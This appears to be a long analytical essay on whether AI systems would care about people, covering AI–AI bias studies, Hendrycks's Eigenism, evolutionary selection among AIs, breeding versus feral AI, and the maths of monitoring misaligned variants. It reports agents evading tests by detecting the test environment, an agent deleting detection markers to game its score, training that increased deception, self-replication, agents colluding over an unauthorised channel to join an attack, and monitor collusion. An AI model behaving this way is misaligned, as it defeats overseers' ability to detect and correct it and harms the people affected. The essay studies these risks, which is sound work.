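Existing models show a preference that could work against people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They gave the models two descriptions of each item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The team showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. They also asked 13 people to choose without knowing who had written what, to check whether the AI-written texts were simply better.

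| Items and the model that described them | Language models chose the AI's text | People chose the AI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and small or absent for films. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were so few human judges, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. But if current models show the same preference and companies let them choose suppliers or job applicants, people who do their own writing could lose business without any AI intending to harm them.

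If this were the nepotism that Hendrycks predicts, each model should favour its own text most, since a copy of itself is its closest relative. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by reanalysing the team's 21,828 valid choices. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given how appealing its writing was to the other models and how much it liked AI-written text in general. The uncertainty range is −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The reanalysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more.

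The models therefore seem to favor the same style. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which models gave higher scores to text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it. A person who wrote in that style, or used an AI to do so, should benefit too. A shared preference for a style is much less dangerous to people than loyalty among AIs would be, and changing the style of the text can remove the disadvantage.

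### Care through a shared history

In a later paper, *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes a kind of kinship that could include people. He treats an AI's identity as a pattern of information that others can partly share, and argues that the AI has reason to value others' wellbeing in proportion to how much of that pattern they carry. He calls this proportion connectedness. In his simplest formula, everyone who carries a piece of information gets an equal share of the credit for it, so widely shared information adds very little to connectedness.

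Suppose an AI's pattern contains 100 units of information:

- 60 units are general knowledge that a million people and AIs have.
- 30 units are private to the AI.
- 10 units are memories that it shares with one person it has worked with for years.

The AI gets credit for all 30 private units and half of the shared memories, so its connectedness to its own pattern is 0.35. The person gets credit for the other half of the memories, so the AI's connectedness to that person is 0.05. The AI should therefore value that person's wellbeing one-seventh as much as its own. Its connectedness to a stranger who shares only the general knowledge is 0.0000006, so it should value the stranger's wellbeing less than 1/500,000 as much as its own.

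Hendrycks concludes that, on this theory, learning from human writing gives an AI almost no reason to care about people in general, because every other model has learned from the same writing. He recommends giving people personal AIs with private memories, so that each AI would lose part of itself if it lost its companion. He expects these AIs to defend their companions, so an attack on humanity would also be an attack on many AIs.

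An AI can copy what it shares with a person, so the proposal has the same problem as other leverage based on being irreplaceable. If the AI in the example made nine copies of itself, eleven parties would carry the memories, and the person's connectedness would fall from 0.05 to about 0.009. People without an AI companion would depend on other people's AIs to protect them.

The theory also describes what an AI has reason to value, which may differ from what it will value. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable minds will naturally come to care in this way. As evidence, he cites studies in which AIs preferred systems that shared their traits and acted to protect other models from being shut down. Those results suggest that AIs may identify with one another, which would be bad for people unless the AIs also identified with people.

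### Whether all intelligence converges

In a last version of the argument, any sufficiently intelligent system will come to see the world as people do, whatever it learned from. The best-known scientific form of this idea comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. A representation is the pattern of numbers a network uses internally to stand for something, such as a picture of a dog.

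Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which items different networks treated as most similar to each other. Among 78 networks trained on images, the more capable ones matched one another more closely. Better language models also matched image models more closely, although they had learned only from text. But the highest score between the two kinds was about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers said they could not tell how much of the gap was noise.

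Later tests gave mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matching examples, and the results came very close to the second model's own representations. But both models had learned from human text, so this is weak evidence about minds with other origins. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some standard measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even by chance. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, although different networks still represented the same items as close neighbours.

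Even complete convergence of representations would not give an AI human goals, because representing how things are doesn't determine which outcomes to prefer. Two chess players who understand a position equally well still want opposite results, and a better understanding makes each a more dangerous opponent. Betley's team changed what GPT-4o was willing to do to people with only 6,000 examples, and so few examples can have changed very little of its knowledge. Shared representations could still help people build care into an AI, because an AI that already had an accurate concept of human welfare would only need to be given the right attitude towards it.

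Some people hope that greater intelligence will also bring moral agreement, since people have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and animals as their knowledge has grown. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knew them would act on them. The second condition might not hold. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. An AI that adopted Kant's ethics would not kill people or lie to them, but might have little interest in whether they lived well.

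## What evolution among AI systems would favour

Even if developers built an AI that cared about people, there would still be other developers' AIs and altered copies of the original. If versions that cared less spread faster, they could end up with most of the resources even though no single AI had changed its goals. Richards and colleagues expect evolution to push AI towards cooperating with people. Others expect the opposite. Which happens depends largely on who decides which AIs get copied.

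### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another.
- **Inheritance.** New individuals resemble the ones they came from.
- **Differential success.** Some kinds of individual spread or last better than others because of their traits.

Nothing here mentions genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions.

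AI systems already vary, since companies train different models and customers give them different instructions. But a thousand copies of one model with the same instructions do not vary, so deleting half of them would leave copies just like the ones deleted. Agents built on that model can still vary, because they can have different tools and memories.

Inheritance is easy for software, because copying a file passes on everything in it. A newly trained model can also inherit traits from an older one, since developers reuse data and methods and often train new models on text that older ones wrote. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that training on such text can pass on traits nobody can see in it. They gave a model a liking for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite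 animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

AI systems differ in success too. Companies run popular models on more chips and build new versions from them, and they retire the others.

So AI development meets the conditions, at least loosely. But the conditions do not determine which traits will spread. A company that copies only its most honest model meets them just as well as one that copies only its most profitable model.

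### Why competition might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. He expects selfish AIs to win because the companies and armies that use AI compete with each other.

A company that lets AI make more of its decisions saves time and money, so its rivals have to do the same. The companies give their AIs broad goals, such as finding new ways to make money, along with some limits. One might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. AIs that are hard to switch off will also last longer. If a company has two equally good systems and its daily operations depend on one of them, it will probably scrap the other.

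Each of these advantages may be small, but they add up over generations. Hendrycks thinks AIs designing their own successors could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. For now, major models appear months apart, and people choose what to train them for.

He also argues that competition has been making AI less safe for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text, and their developers have discovered some of their abilities only after releasing them. This is good evidence that developers will trade understanding for performance, but not that the systems have become more selfish, since an opaque system can still do what its users want.

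Evolution does sometimes produce cooperation. Apart from kin selection, which would favour AIs helping similar AIs, Hendrycks considers two ways this happens:

- In reciprocity, an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour, or helps in order to get a good reputation. Vampire bats share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. But people rarely cooperate with ravens, and he expects that very capable AIs would have as little to gain from people.
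- In group selection, groups whose members help one another beat groups whose members don't. A group of AIs and people would lose to a group of AIs alone, unless the people added something. Competition between groups can also make them vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

Reciprocity or group selection could make AIs cooperate with each other while leaving people out, but only if people had little to contribute, so neither process protects people any more than their usefulness already does.

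### Breeding as an alternative

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, such as the evolution of wild animals, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, the changes between generations are mostly small and undirected, and nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

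AI development is far from evolution in the wild. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, so a new model can have dozens of "parents", and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. Lewontin's conditions hold whether a breeder or a drought does the selecting, but the two can favour opposite traits. Wild animals often gain from being aggressive, whereas people kill dogs that bite, or don't let them breed.

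Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is a better model for AI than natural selection in the wild. AI stays domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and it "goes feral" if it starts copying itself without their supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among feral AIs would be very dangerous. They also stress that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

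Competition between companies could still produce something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. Pan Am went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, in part because the attack exposed its poor security and led to expensive lawsuits. Nuclear power has also become safer under heavy regulation.

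The comparison with airlines is less reassuring than it looks, because passengers are on the plane when it crashes and a crash is impossible to hide. An AI that cheats on its owner's behalf harms other people, and its owner may welcome the result. Buyers select for what they want themselves, so other people's interests depend on laws that make the buyer or the seller pay for the damage. Boudry and Friederich do mention regulation and liability, which probably matter more in their examples than consumer choice does.

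They also consider an AI that understands how people select it and pretends to be docile. They argue that an AI would do this only if it already had something to hide, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. This is a fair point about evolution, but it does little to reduce the worry about deception itself. As they acknowledge, an AI could acquire an unwanted goal through a mistake in training and then hide it.

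### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. They think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, since viruses cause great harm without any intelligence.

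AI could also evolve faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says that AIs could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for helpful mutations to arise by chance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* says that a language model might even predict what it needed to survive and then find code that provided it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

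Maarten Boudry based his reply, a letter to the journal, on a longer essay. The disagreement is mostly about how safe breeding is and how close AI has come to escaping it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues. Farmers breed animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, but developers breed AIs for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves. Companies now want agents that can write software, spend money and work for long periods without help, and an agent with those abilities has many more ways to evade its owner's control.

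They also point out that anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some users will select for addictiveness or for skill at hacking. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders created the many kinds of dog, and that such variety makes it less likely that every lineage turns selfish. He says AIs that criminals breed for crime are still products of breeding, and that the criminals are at fault. He is right that this is breeding, but the victims would be no better off. Mutual dependence would not protect them either, because a person would have chosen to attack them.

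In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they can miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tested it 10,000 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. If people then used it a billion times a day, it would fail this way about 10,000 times a day.

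In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but says it has always been one, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He doubts that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools its users.

This is the weakest part of Boudry's case. Developers keep the models that do well on tests and with customers, and build the next ones from them. A model that did well by misleading people would therefore have more descendants than one that did badly by being honest. Boudry notes elsewhere, correctly, that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, but this penalises only the deception they catch.

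### Experiments with evolving programs

The oldest evidence comes from digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray started a system called Tierra with one program of 80 instructions. Random errors supplied variation, the programs competed for memory and processing time, and new kinds of program evolved that Ray had not designed. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They could not copy themselves, so they ran their neighbours' copying code. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

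*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes how programs in Avida, a later system, evolved to evade a breeder's controls. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then began to rise again, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying while they were in it. Ofria then made the test look like the normal environment. The programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by chance.

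These programs were too simple to intend anything. An imperfect test favoured whichever ones happened to get past it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that attempts to eradicate feral AIs could have the same effect.

Experiments with language models have so far mostly been selective breeding. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite its own code, kept an archive of the versions and let the better ones produce more offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real programming problems, up from 20 per cent. Boudry stresses that people chose the tests that determined which agents reproduced. The team also ran a version that rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.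 Human control of reproduction did not prevent this, because people were selecting agents by their scores.

Selection by customers can have a similar result. Batu El and James Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences:

| Task | Gain in success | Change in dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
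| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less honest despite instructions to stick to the truth. Language models played the audiences, so the effects may differ in size with real customers. But their direction supports Hendrycks's point that competition for human approval can favour deception, even if no AI escapes human control.

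Selection doesn't always favour the ruthless. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where successful players made up more of the next round. All three companies' models usually survived. Google's models exploited partners who cooperated too readily. OpenAI's kept cooperating even in hostile company and did badly as a result, while Anthropic's was the quickest to forgive. Which strategies succeeded depended on who else was playing and how long the game was likely to last. Every player in these tournaments could reward and punish the others, but people might be unable to reward or punish a superintelligence.

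None of these systems had escaped human control. The evidence that one could escape comes from studies of self-copying. Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that evolution did not cause this behaviour. Feral evolution would also require the copies to change and pass on their changes, because exact copies add no variation.

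### Measuring whether an AI system can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose checking an AI system for five properties:

1. It can start new copies of itself.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
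3. It has ways of changing these, such as rewriting its own instructions.
4. Something rewards some versions over others, whether a test, a market or escape from deletion.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Items 1 to 4 amount to Lewontin's conditions plus the ability to reproduce, and item 5 determines how much harm could follow. Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid systems to rent computers or deploy themselves without human approval.

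The proposal is useful because a company could already check most of the properties it lists, without settling whether AIs have goals. But it sets no thresholds. An ordinary coding assistant with a memory might have three or four of the properties, so a regulator would need to decide how much of each is too much. Pedigrees would help only with developers who agreed to keep them.

Müller and colleagues want stricter rules now because they think the possible harm is so great. Boudry objects that excessive caution can kill people too, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so both sides agree on the most urgent measure, though they disagree about how soon anyone will need it.

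### When misaligned variants spread

Mohseni works out how strong the controls on AI variants would have to be. Suppose variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share x_a and keeps the rest. A misaligned variant leaves people nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources.

On average, the misaligned variant keeps 1 − σq, while the aligned one keeps 1 − x_a. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

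σq < x_a

In words, they spread if the loss they can expect from sanctions is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. Suppose aligned variants leave people a tenth of the resources and a sanction removes half of what a detected variant has:

| Chance of detection | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variant keeps on average | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | die out |
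| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | hold steady |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | spread |

At a detection rate of 0.1, misaligned variants that began as 1 per cent of the population would make up half of it after about 85 rounds of growth.

People might have to use AIs as monitors, since only an AI could follow what other AIs were doing. If the monitors come from the same population, some of them will be misaligned and will fail to report what they find. Let z be the misaligned fraction of the population, and suppose that the probability of detection is 0.3 × (1 − z). It falls to the critical level of 0.2 when z is one third. Misaligned variants die out if z is below one third, but above that they take over, as each new one makes detection even less likely.

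A population could cross this line without any gradual evolution. If one model ran more than a third of the monitors, a single faulty update could push the population across it in a day. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Under the formula, if a sanction removed everything a detected variant had, detection would need to exceed only 0.1, and the tipping point would rise to two thirds. If technology let people live well on a thousandth of the resources, and aligned variants left them only that, even very weak sanctions would be enough. But the model assumes that monitors never punish an aligned variant by mistake. If they wrongly sanctioned 10 per cent of aligned variants, aligned variants would keep 0.855 on average, and detection of misaligned ones would have to exceed 0.29.

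Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people misbehave only when they expect to get away with it. A capable AI could do the same, which would make its misbehaviour harder to detect.

Even if every AI cares about people to some degree, together they can still treat people badly. If one AI leaves land for people, all the others that care about people benefit, but only the giver loses the use of the land. Mohseni shows that when AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, people's share falls to or below the pre-AI baseline if at least one AI with resources is not aligned enough. One generous AI would not be enough to prevent this, because the others would outgrow it.

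These results assume that AIs which keep more resources spread faster. Today's AIs own nothing, and companies copy the ones that sell. Mohseni allows for this by counting any loss to a misaligned variant as a sanction, including being retired by its developer or losing its customers. By that definition, domestication is a system of sanctions, and Boudry's optimism amounts to believing that σq is high.

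### How reliable sanctions have been

Two events of 2026 give some idea of how developers behave when sanctions are expensive. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a faulty flagship product, in a market where delay is costly, is the kind of sanction that domestication relies on.

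One detected case is not enough to establish how often such tests catch faulty models, because nobody knows how many faulty models have passed. Withholding a model from release keeps it from customers, but it may still have descendants. If OpenAI built its next model from this one, that model could inherit the fault.

Anthropic provided evidence to the contrary in February when, according to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A company may reasonably argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. But the sanction now depends on the company's lead and is weakest when the race is closest, as Hendrycks would predict. In the worked example, if competition reduced the sanction from 0.5 to 0.25, the detection rate would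 have to exceed 0.4. Monitors who caught 30 per cent of misaligned variants would no longer be enough, even if such variants were rare.

Both sanctions were also promises that companies made to themselves. They could become more dependable if a law applied them to every company, since none would then fall behind its competitors by complying.

### AIs as checks on each other

The science fiction writer and physicist David Brin would rely on AIs to police one another. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he points out that people already face opponents cleverer than themselves, such as predatory lawyers, and deal with them by hiring lawyers of their own. He wants each AI to have a registered identity and a reputation to lose, and to gain by exposing wrongdoing by other AIs. Boudry similarly expects docile AIs to hunt down feral ones.

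A plot among many independent AIs would be hard to keep secret. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of 100 AIs would report it would be about 37 per cent. With 1,000 AIs, it would be about 1 in 23,000. These figures assume that each AI decides separately. A thousand copies of one model in the same situation would probably all make the same choice, and the chance of silence could then be as high as 99 per cent. Brin's scheme therefore needs AIs that really differ, built by developers who do not share models or training data.

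Copies have already worked together in ways nobody had approved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The episode shows that keeping agents apart is harder than it sounds, but it doesn't show that rivals would collude, because these agents came from one company and had similar tasks.

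Rivals can collude as well. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Each firm gained at its customers' expense. People would be in the customers' position if AIs found that they would lose less by dividing the world's resources than by fighting over them.

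Even without collusion, rivalry protects people only if some rival gains by protecting them. European powers competed fiercely in the late nineteenth century, and at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies. So competition among the strong can occasionally save the weak, but Siam's independence depended on its location, and it still had to give up territory to both powers.

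Boudry draws a more hopeful lesson from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and arms races rarely end in a lasting victory. The chytrid fungus is a serious exception. A 2019 study found that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which had probably gone extinct. The fungus can live on many species, so it survives the loss of any one of them. A feral AI that could run without human help would likewise survive the loss of humans. Boudry acknowledges that humans are another exception, but replies that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. That reply again relies on AIs that people have managed to align.

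### An agent that does not evolve

One superintelligence might come to dominate all the others. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". He worries that unrestrained competition could favour agents that devote no resources to the things that make life worth living, because agents that do would fall behind. He argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, since it would have no competitors to keep up with.

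A dominant AI that copied itself exactly would escape natural selection, because even billions of copies give selection nothing to act on if they don't vary. Computers can make copying errors extremely rare. A standard 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would miss a random error only about once in 10^77 cases. Copies could still diverge as they learned from different experiences, so the AI would have to check their goals and correct or delete any copy whose goals had changed. In Mohseni's terms, it would need a σ of 1 and a q close to 1 among its own copies.

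Hendrycks thinks a single AI is unlikely because many useful AIs already exist, different users want different things, and a varied group of AIs tends to make better decisions than any one of them. Boudry and Friederich think that even if there were many superintelligent AIs, they would escape blind selection because they would plan their own development rather than leave it to "a bumbling process".

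Foresight alone may not be enough, though. Suppose several AIs care about people and foresee that this will slow their growth. One that keeps caring may lose ground to one that stops, and knowing this doesn't remove the pressure to stop. They could escape that pressure by making a binding agreement, which would have much the same effect as Bostrom's singleton.

If an AI has no rivals and does not evolve, its treatment of people would depend on the goals it had when it took control and on any leverage people still held. An AI that cares about people would be safer without evolution, because no rival could outgrow it by caring less, and it could keep caring for as long as it existed. An AI that doesn't care about people would be more dangerous, because selection would not produce a kinder version and there would be no other AIs whose good opinion or property laws it needed.

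## Whether humans and AI could come to share one evolutionary fate

Selection would favour AIs that looked after people if an AI could leave descendants only when its human partners did. An animal's cells are in that position. A liver cell dies with the animal however fast it divides, and its genes reach the next generation only through the animal's young, so a cell that damages the body usually makes its own genes less likely to be passed on.

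In an evolutionary transition in individuality, formerly separate reproducers become parts of one unit that reproduces as a whole. Animals evolved from single cells this way, and the complex cells that make up animals and plants evolved from two kinds of microbe. If people and AI went through such a transition, an AI that harmed the people in its unit would leave fewer descendants, so selection would weed out that behaviour even if no AI cared about anyone.

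### Relatives and unrelated partners

Some evolutionary transitions join relatives, such as the cells of an animal, which all descend from one fertilised egg. These cells have nearly the same genes, so they have little to gain from competing. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that relatives mainly need a life cycle that lets the group reproduce as a unit. Even then, control can fail. *The first major transition* (2026) gives the example of cancer, which can result when a body loses control of how its cells multiply.

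Other transitions join partners that are unrelated, as people and AI would be. Each partner can reproduce alone at first, and each might gain by exploiting the other. Rainey says that such partners need aligned reproductive interests, so that neither gains offspring at the other's expense, and joint inheritance, in which a pair's offspring receive both partners and resemble the pair they came from.

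Outside conditions can supply much of this, as an experiment in Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) shows. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the team let 30 of the communities seed two new wells each and discarded the rest. When the team chose the communities at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When the team chose the yellowest communities instead, both strains survived.

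The bacteria had not evolved to limit their own growth. When green cells crowded out the red ones, the experimenters discarded the whole well. Rainey expects that with longer selection of this kind, the strains would evolve ways to keep the balance themselves. Mathematical models support him, but the experiment did not run long enough to show it. The method also worked only because no cell could leave its well.

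Complete mergers of unrelated partners may be rare. The merger that produced the complex cell seems to have happened only once. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight studies, six of which list this merger as an improbable step. Mills and colleagues reply that an event can be unique without being improbable, for example if the Earth's environment was unsuitable for it earlier. One case is too few to settle how likely another merger would be.

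### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing interdependence could turn people and AI into one unit of selection. They imagine an AI that spreads through the world's institutions, learns from people and changes its own code, but does not reproduce. In the extreme case they describe, the AI would be an informational centre that coordinates human behaviour, while people would "provide the reproductive, energetic, and embodied functions".

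The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists proposed early signs of a shared evolutionary fate. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can reach, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These signs show that people are coming to depend on AI, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will depend on people or that the two will ever reproduce together. People have depended on farming and writing for thousands of years without forming a new individual with either.

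Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that AI began as a human invention, more like agriculture or language than a free-living microbe. In a 2026 paper, Rainey takes up this difference by asking what would have to be true for a human invention to become part of a new individual. He describes three ways this might happen but doesn't predict that it will.

### Three routes

An AI could shape human evolution without reproducing at all. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, since developers keep retraining them and they persist without offspring. People would be bound to such an AI if those who worked well with it found partners and raised children more easily. Very little would bind the AI to people. It might need them as a group for whatever they still supplied, but it would lose nothing when a particular family died out.

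Rainey does not count this as a full transition because humans and AI do not reproduce as a pair. It would come closer if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. But people would still be adapting to a system that had no stake in any one of them.

AI lineages that reproduce and evolve by themselves could instead form partnerships with people. Each side would be bound to the other if it left more descendants with a partner than without one. Rainey expects these partnerships to need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners, as biological ones do. No such AI lineages are established today, and nothing ties an AI's copies to particular people.

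The path to a shared evolutionary fate has to begin with AIs that evolve outside a breeder's control, so people would face the danger before a shared fate could protect them. The microbes that formed the complex cell also started out independent, but one ended up inside the other, which tied their survival together. A family has no comparable way to enclose an AI that can run on computers anywhere.

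Rainey's clearest candidate for a shared evolutionary fate is an AI that parents pass on to their children. In his 2023 paper, he imagined a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. This law would be enough to make humans and their AIs reproduce together, without anyone putting the AI into human genes, because each child would inherit both its parents' genes and an AI shaped by its parents' lives.

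A rule that an AI can leave copies only with its family's children would restrain the AI. Suppose an AI that serves its family well leaves two copies per generation, one with each of two children. A variant diverts the family's money to its own computing, so the family can afford only one child and the variant leaves only one copy. If the two lineages began with equal numbers, the variant's lineage would be outnumbered 32 to 1 after five generations.

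The rule would constrain people less than the device at first. Rainey notes that the device depends on its owner from the start, but the owner can do without it. He expects selection to make people dependent on the device too.

Besides the missing law, AIs would have to differ between families and stay within them, which they don't do today. Rainey makes a similar point about the microbes in people's bodies, which would form a unit with their hosts if babies got them only from their mothers and people never exchanged them afterwards. Parents already hand down phones and subscriptions, but the AI on those phones comes from a company that can replace it for every family at once. A child's AI may therefore resemble the company's latest product more than it resembles the parents' AI. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups could serve their own ends by altering what parents pass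 on.

Businesses might reproduce faster than families. Schönfeldt observes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that most organisations do not produce offspring because training people and transferring a structure is expensive. If AI agents held a firm's knowledge and routines, the firm could copy the agents, hire new staff and start a daughter company. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

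Schönfeldt's analysis is preliminary and theoretical. The unit it describes also offers people little protection, because the daughter company inherits the AI but hires new people. A firm that harmed a worker would only have to pay for a replacement, and a firm that operated without workers could reproduce even more cheaply.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An animal's cells share their interests about as closely as any partners in biology, yet some escape the animal's fate. An ordinary cancer dies with its host, but a transmissible cancer survives because its living cells pass from one animal to another. Dogs spread one such cancer mainly by mating, Tasmanian devils spread theirs by biting, and several kinds of shellfish have them too.

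Rainey uses these cancers to show that a lineage can arise inside a host, start evolving independently and harm the species it came from. The devils' tumour descends from the cells of a devil, but that ancestry does not protect other devils from it. The comparison suggests that a human origin would not be enough to keep an independent AI lineage from harming humans.

Rainey also describes a better outcome. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited their group could become the cells that founded new groups, which made them part of the group's life cycle. Whether this happened depended on conditions outside the cells.

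Even a transmissible cancer needs living hosts, which can limit how much harm selection favours. One that spreads among dogs has lasted for thousands of years and seldom kills. An AI that needed no host would not face that limit.

### Binding an AI through its identity

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks recommends AI companions whose private memories of a person would be part of their identity. This would tie them to people through identity instead of offspring, an approach he calls "identity engineering". *The Artificial Self* supports his starting point by arguing that how an AI models itself affects how it behaves.

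Copying those memories would reduce the person's share of the credit, as in the earlier example. But even without extra copies, Hendrycks's simplest formula may give the AI no reason to keep the person alive.

In that example, the AI's connectedness was 0.35 to itself and 0.05 to the person, because they shared a tenth of the AI's pattern. The AI adds up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by connectedness. If it and the person each have a wellbeing of 1, the total is 0.40, leaving aside the tiny amount from general knowledge. If the person dies, the AI becomes the only holder of the shared memories and gets all the credit for them, so its connectedness to itself rises to 0.40 and the total stays the same. If it could then use the person's land and energy to raise its own wellbeing to 1.1, the total would be 0.44, and the AI would prefer the person dead.

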